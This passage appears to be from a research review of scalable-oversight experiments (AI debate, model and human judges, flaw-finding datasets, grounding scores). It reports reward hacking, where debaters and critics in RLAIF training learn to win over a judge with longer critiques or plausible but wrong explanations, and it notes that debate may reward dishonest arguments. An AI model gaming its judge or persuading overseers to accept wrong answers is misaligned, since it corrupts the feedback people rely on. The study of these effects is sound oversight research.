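A stricter test is forward simulation, a kind of transfer question in which people study an AI system's decisions and explanations and then predict its output for new inputs. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments with incorrect explanations measured how accurate people were when working with the AI. Those experiments' results could therefore reflect changes in trust or reliance rather than understanding.

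Explanations that look good may teach people little. In exploratory comparisons, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations by language models gave learners no advantage over working things out for themselves, even when a model had rated the explanations highly. Short explanations by human experts did help the learners who had started out ahead. Other explanations also help. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), the type of explanation people received had a large effect on how well they understood an autonomous vehicle's driving scenarios (p < 0.001). The effect on their general knowledge of AI was borderline (p = 0.052), so they may have learned about those scenarios without learning much they could use elsewhere.

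How researchers word the question also affects what people report. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 developers wrote some code themselves and produced some with a language model. All of them agreed in interviews that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. But when they rated how well they understood the code they had just produced, only 12 rated the generated code lower, while 18 rated the two equally and three rated the generated code higher. The tasks may have been simple enough for many of them to understand both. People may also find it easier to admit to a general weakness than to notice it in a particular case.

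Effort predicts comprehension no better than confidence does. *ReLay* (2026) tested 50 participants' comprehension of human-written research summaries and of summaries they developed in conversation with an AI. Participants who exchanged more messages with the AI did not gain significantly more from the conversation. Those who said they knew the topic well tended, if anything, to score lower, but the researchers did not correct this result for the many such comparisons they made.

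### Finding the flaw

A judge may reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI has measured whether judges correctly accept or reject a solution, and much less often whether they identify the real problem. If judges become less accurate on harder questions, the debates may just be harder to assess, or debaters may be winning more often with specious arguments. The second possibility is more worrying because debate would then reward dishonesty. Researchers can check which is happening if they know where the flaws are.

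Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, with more than 2,400 items that experts marked as reliable. Each dataset includes correct and flawed solutions, and for most of the flawed ones, experts have recorded where the error is or what is wrong. Researchers can therefore ask judges whether a solution is flawed and, separately, what the flaw is.

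Even experts find the second question difficult. On arguments about whether a computer program was correct, human experts achieved an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1 at telling accurate arguments from inaccurate ones (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). But they identified the recorded error in only 60% of the inaccurate arguments, and in only 26% of those that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. The latter are especially relevant to debate, because a judge who agrees with a conclusion has little reason to look for mistakes in the argument for it. The experts often disagreed with one another, though, so some of these items may have no single right answer. A language model also decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may have made mistakes.

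Three other datasets, built to test AI models, could supply further items:

- *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logical and scientific reasoning. Three annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution and the type of error, and reviewed one another's objections when they disagreed.
- *MMErroR* (2026) contains 1,997 chains of reasoning about images, each with a planted error of one of four types. Human reviewers discarded any chain whose error was ambiguous.
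- *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) sorts the steps in AI-written solutions to puzzles into categories, including "fortuitous correctness", where a flawed premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion.

Researchers would have to rewrite many of these items as short arguments that a layperson could follow, and check that the arguments labeled sound really are. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 39 steps in human-written reasoning that had failed an automated check of their logic. In 21 cases the person who wrote the step had reasoned badly, in 11 the software had mistranslated it, and in 7 the dataset's own annotations were wrong. A judge who spotted one of the 21 reasoning errors would lose marks if the argument was marked sound in the answer key.

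A flaw-finding test should include sound arguments, because otherwise judges can do well by objecting to every argument. Telling judges that an argument has exactly one flaw makes the task easier than real oversight, where an argument may have none or several.

In a debate, the opponent is supposed to point out the flaw, which complicates the test. Once B has said that the old crossing proves nothing about a girder that has rusted since, an official can name the flaw by repeating B's words. Researchers could test whether she recognises a good objection by having B raise three objections, only one of them valid, and asking her which one damages A's case.

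### A related question after the debate

Carro and colleagues ran a transfer test with 89 people. It followed the same procedure as their ordinary debates, except that the final question was about a different subject within the same general topic. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

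Before the debate, 45 of 89 judges (50.56%) were right. Afterwards, 52 of 89 (58.43%) were right about the new subject. This is weak evidence for Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of debate transfers to related subjects. The 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. If all 89 judges had guessed at random, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 14% of the time.

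The two percentages also come from different questions, and the later ones may have been easier. A group that answered the second question without reading a debate would have provided a proper baseline. Across all the human experiments, judges averaged 48.5% before reading anything, so the questions were probably close to a coin flip for most people, but this average doesn't show how hard the second questions were for these 89 judges.

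Carro and colleagues also compare these judges with those who read an ordinary debate and then answered a second time about the same subject. That group ended at 57.6%, less than a point from the transfer group. However, the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in favour of the transfer group to 13.3 points in favour of the ordinary-debate group. The ordinary-debate group ended only 7.6 points above guessing, so a true advantage of that size, which the interval allows, would mean there was no transfer.

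To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers have to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and collect enough data to rule out any larger difference. With a 5-point margin, they would need roughly 1,700 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of succeeding, even if the conditions were identical.

Even clear evidence of transfer would not show that judges had understood the arguments. Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that a general belief, for example that supersonic airliners have existed, favours the true answer on every specific subject. Before any debate, judges' general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time. The debaters also had to argue in line with one general position or the other. A judge could come to believe that supersonic airliners have existed, perhaps because the debater who said so sounded more confident, remember nothing else from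 the debate about American policy, and then correctly guess that the accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight.

The results for the two groups of judges fit this explanation. Those who began with the true general belief did no better on the new question (29 of 41 right, down from 30 before the debate). Those who began with the false one improved from 15 of 48 right to 23, about the score expected from guessing. The debate may have made them doubt their general belief without teaching them much about the topic. Carro and colleagues could have tested this by asking about the general belief again at the end.

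A better transfer question would make the general belief suggest the wrong answer. After the debate about American policy, researchers could ask whether Concorde could have flown all the way from Paris to Dallas at supersonic speed in 1980. A judge who had learned only that supersonic airliners existed might well say yes, while one who had followed the argument would say no, remembering that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights over its territory.

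## What model judges can show about human ones

Unlike a person, a language model can start each session with no memory of the last one, so researchers can show it the same debate twice with one element changed and see whether its verdict changes. Model judges are also cheap. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, estimate that running and judging 976 debates about programming problems cost $58, not counting the initial answers.

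Results from model judges are useful in themselves, since developers already use models to grade other models. Applying them to people takes further assumptions.

### When a model can stand in for a person

Suppose a model judge rules that a lorry may not cross a bridge, whether page 12 describes a rusted girder or a rusted handrail. The page evidently did not decide the model's verdict. To conclude the same about county officials, researchers would need reason to think that officials respond to the same parts of the debate as the model does. The officials and the model would also need similar prior knowledge, because a judge who already knows the answer has little use for page 12. Officials also get bored, skim, and care more about some bridges than others, while a model receives the whole text every time.

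Testing more models only partly helps. Different models learn from much of the same text, so fourteen of them may all make a mistake that few people would. The only way to find out whether they do is to give people and models the same task.

### The same answer with different explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated the effect of an answer from the effect of the argument for it. They had GPT-5.4 mini answer 180 questions about images such as charts and medical scans, and it got 96 wrong. Fourteen models then judged whether each answer was correct. The judges always saw the image, and they saw the answer either alone or with an explanation.

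Three kinds of explanation supported the answer: the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini wrote while answering, a plain justification it wrote afterwards, and a version rewritten using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments or threats. The two controls were filler that could accompany almost any image and reasoning copied from a different question in the same field.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
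|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

When answers came with a supporting explanation, the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The explanations mainly made the judges more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

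Cai and colleagues found no clear average change in discrimination ($d'$), the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but this doesn't show that it stayed the same. For plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change in $d'$ runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The average rejection rates imply a starting $d'$ of only about 0.5, so the explanations could have made the judges noticeably better or worse.

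The controls suggest that the judges were responding to the content of the explanations. Filler made them slightly less likely to accept an answer, though this may be because the published example ends with only "moderate confidence" in the answer. Reasoning from another question made them reject far more answers, both right and wrong. The judges could apparently tell when an explanation was about the wrong chart, but an explanation that fitted the answer made them more likely to accept that answer even when the image contradicted it.

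Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain justifications. Three models rated how much rhetoric each explanation contained, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with how much the explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers.

Each model judged the same answer with and without an explanation, so the researchers could see when individual verdicts changed. Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" when they saw it alone accepted it 36–39% of the time with a supporting explanation, and 10% of the time with filler. The 10% is roughly how often judges would have changed their verdicts anyway. Researchers could not easily get these figures from people, who would remember having rejected the answer.

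The models behind these averages differed widely. When judges saw an explanation supporting a wrong answer, rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points among the eight open-source models but rose for two proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers also set each model's reasoning to the lowest available level, though explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when judges had to reason before giving a verdict.

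Four people rated the quality of a sample of the items. For coherence, they gave the supporting explanations about 4.5 out of 5 and the controls about 1.9. They did not judge the answers, so the study has no evidence on whether people's thresholds would move in the same way.

### Whether the judge could see the difference

Some of these judges may have accepted wrong answers because they could not make out the image. Cai and colleagues partly tested this with 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. The judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions without persuasive explanations and 77% with them, roughly half the drop in the main experiment. Being able to read the image seems to have reduced the effect of persuasion but not removed it.

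*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) raises a related objection to experiments that change the evidence. To test whether a judge uses an image, researchers can edit the image so that the correct verdict changes, and leave the written reasoning alone. Suppose a bar on a chart reaches 30, but the reasoning gives its height as 40. If the researchers redraw the bar at 40, a judge who rejected the reasoning before should now accept it. An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the judge ignored the chart, because the judge may have looked at it and failed to register the change.

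Their grounding score is

$$G = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after a harmless re-encoding}).$$

The second term corrects for judges whose verdicts change when the image file changes in a way that should not matter. Khanbayov and Kurban then add a detection test on the original image. The judge scores an accurate piece of reasoning and a version with one visual error, and the detection rate $D_r$ is how often it prefers the accurate one. Under their assumptions, $D_r$ equals the share of original images that the judge reads correctly. If $N$ is the rate of verdict changes after harmless re-encoding, the drop in reading accuracy caused by the edit is

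$$(D_r - G) - N.$$

Suppose a judge reads 90% of the original images correctly but only 50% of the edited ones, and changes its verdict after 5% of harmless re-encodings. Its grounding score is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The formula gives (0.90 − 0.45) − 0.05 = 0.40, so 40 percentage points of its apparent failure to use the image come from the edited images being harder to read. The score alone might suggest that the judge ignores the image about half the time.

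Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. The grounding score was no higher than the detection rate in 35 of the 36 judge-dataset combinations. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the visual error every time but scored zero on grounding, though that dataset had only 22 questions.

The formula depends on fairly strong assumptions. The judge must base its verdict on a single feature of the image, and must never misread the original as showing exactly the false value in the altered reasoning. The second assumption fails when a feature has only two possible values, as in two of the four datasets. A judge that cannot see the image could prefer the accurate reasoning up to half the time by luck, so a detection rate near 0.5 is little evidence that a judge can see anything. Several judges had average detection rates between 0.48 and 0.65.

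The objection doesn't depend on those assumptions, and it applies equally to people. If the word "handrail" is smudged in the scan of page 12, an official could study the page carefully and still give the same verdict on both versions. Researchers can check for this by showing the page to a separate group and asking which of two descriptions matches it. If that group can't tell, the officials' unchanged verdicts are not evidence that they deferred to anyone.

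### Checking a critique or taking its word for it

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this debate with open consultancy, which had no critic, and measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. Debate improved macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, but had no detectable effect in the other two.

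The researchers also tried ending the debate after the critic's opening. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, judges gave the same verdict in the short and full versions 94–99% of the time. This shows that the rebuttals added little, but the critic's argument may still have mattered if its opening contained reasons. The paper sometimes describes what the judges saw as the critic's "stance" and sometimes as its opening, while *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, calls it the critic's "original speech". To test the argument itself, the researchers would need judges who saw only whether the critic agreed.

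That missing comparison matters, because the judges' error rates were close to the critic's:

| Debater and judge | Judge's errors, answer only | Judge's errors with critic's opening | Critic's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 18.0% | 20.3% |
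| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% |

A judge who copied the critic would have done about as well as these judges did. The first three benefited because their critics were much more accurate than the judges themselves. The improvement is therefore consistent with deference, and the evidence that the judges did more than defer has to come from their written verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that treat a critique as a claim to verify from judges that treat it as testimony to summarise. In one debate, a program was supposed to build a tree with $n$ points and a given total $s$. The critic argued that the program would accept impossibly small totals. The judge worked out the true minimum, $2n-1$, and made up a test case with $n=3$ and $s=3$, where the total must be at least 5. It rejected the program, which it had accepted without a critic.

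In another debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when $n=0$. The judge wrote a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for that case, and dismissed the objection. The researchers describe this as treating the critique as testimony, but the judge did not defer to the critic. It sided with the proposer based on a check it had invented.

To count such cases, the researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' responses using a questionnaire that asked, for instance, whether the judge had done its own derivation. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the three pairings that benefited had done their own checking in 91–100% of debates, short or full. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of full consultancies but only 31% of full debates and 16% of debates that ended after the critic's opening. The corresponding figures for the smallest Qwen judge were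 67%, 53% and 25%.

One model produced all these labels, and nobody compared a sample of them with human judgements. The researchers also added categories during the review without going back to earlier transcripts. They argue that a constant bias in the reviewer could not explain differences this large, but the bias may not have been constant. The reviewer gave Opus 4.5, a judge from its own model family, between 98% and 100% in every format. A model's written reasoning also has much the same weakness as a person's rationale. The reviewer could assess only what a judge had written, so a judge that checked silently and gave a short verdict would look like one that had checked nothing.

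Even accurate labels would not show that checking made debate work. In both pairings where debate failed, the judge checked less, but the critic was also no better than the judge at assessing answers, so neither copying the critic nor checking its claims would probably have helped much. The researchers acknowledge that both conditions failed in the same pairings and that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

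The researchers also reran verdicts on existing transcripts with different instructions, which would be hard to do with people. Their original prompt told judges to be sceptical and construct their own tests. When they removed this advice, the benefit of debate for the Qwen3.5-35B judge fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge became better at assessing answers in consultancy. When they also used a stronger judge, the benefit was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Removing the advice made the gpt-oss judge worse, however, so we can't tell from these results how the advice would affect people.

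### Rewards that rise while answers get worse

The verdicts in these experiments had no effect on the debaters. In training, a model can learn which answers its judge accepts and produce more of them, whether or not they are correct. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* while training a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the rewards.

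A weaker Gemini model judged each answer eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers had an answer key but did not use it for these rewards. They used it only to track how often the answers were right and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. For the second measurement they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

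where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. It is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for judgement no better than chance.

Suppose that early in training, 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.66 and the MCC is 0.62. Later, only 55 answers are correct, but the judge accepts 53 of those and 33 of the 45 wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.86 while the MCC falls to 0.33, so someone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

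Something like this happened when Kenton and colleagues trained the model without a critic. Its reward rose while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each answer, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when rewards came from the answer key.

The judge did not change during training, so a fall in MCC must come from changes in what it read. But MCC cannot show whether the judge was discriminating less well or accepting answers more readily in general. In the invented example both happen, with $d'$ falling from 1.8 to 1.2 and $c$ from −0.4 to −1.2. Reporting $d'$ and $c$ throughout training would be more informative.

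The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers stabilised training by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. They expect that debaters will usually learn to hack the judge during training unless developers restrict them in some way.

Human judges may also be swayed by length, but this experiment cannot show it, because the models were learning to persuade one particular judge. Training a model for thousands of steps against human verdicts would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to save the model at several points in training, have people judge a sample of its answers from each point, and compare how many they accept with how many are right.

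### People and models on the same questions

Several teams have given similar tasks to both people and models. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models on their science and technology questions. People had become more accurate after a debate, but the models' results were mixed. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief to adopt, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). The team ran over 40 experiments with models, so chance could account for either result.

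The models also started out much more accurate than the human judges. Random switching slightly helped the humans because they started below 50%, but it lowers the accuracy of any group that starts above 50%. If Claude Sonnet 4 had changed about 9% of its verdicts at random, its accuracy would have fallen by the observed 6.3 points. Comparing the changes in accuracy therefore exaggerates how much better people were than models at learning from the debates.

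People and models also differed when they judged in groups. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of model groups, even as the number of judges increased, possibly because the models tended to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them provided little new information.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right 70.1% of the time after debates about COVID-19, and ordinary model judges 69.8%. This similarity doesn't establish that models can replace human judges, because two judges who are each right 70% of the time on true-or-false questions could agree on anything from 40% to 100% of them. To show that the models judged like people, the researchers would need to compare their verdicts on each claim, and ideally which arguments changed their minds.

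The study also used model judges with personas based on human demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the people they were meant to resemble. Their accuracy may make them better supervisors, but it makes them doubtful substitutes for people in research on human error. If a model does not make a sceptical person's mistakes, researchers cannot use it to learn which false arguments would persuade that person.

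Model judges can also be much less accurate than human ones, as they were in Khan and colleagues' consultancies, where the models nearly always chose the answer the consultant argued for. A researcher who studied only those models would have greatly overestimated how easily a consultant could mislead a person.

### Repeating the experiments with people

The methods carry over to people better than the findings do. Researchers can hold an answer fixed and vary its explanation, as Cai and colleagues did, as long as each person sees only one version of an item. They can add a detection test to any experiment that changes the evidence. They can also have human coders independently classify what human judges ask and write in the same transcripts, using the distinction between checking and testimony.

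We can't assume from the model results that people's thresholds move by the same amount, that rebuttals add little for human judges, or that debate protects human verdicts during training. Most of these effects varied a good deal between models or with the instructions.

Model results still help researchers decide which human experiments to run. If a plausible explanation reduced the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 42% to 30%, as it did for the average model, researchers would need about 220 independent verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To detect the 3-point difference between filler and no explanation, they would need about 4,000 per group. They should choose the items without looking at which ones fooled the models, to avoid the selection problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment.
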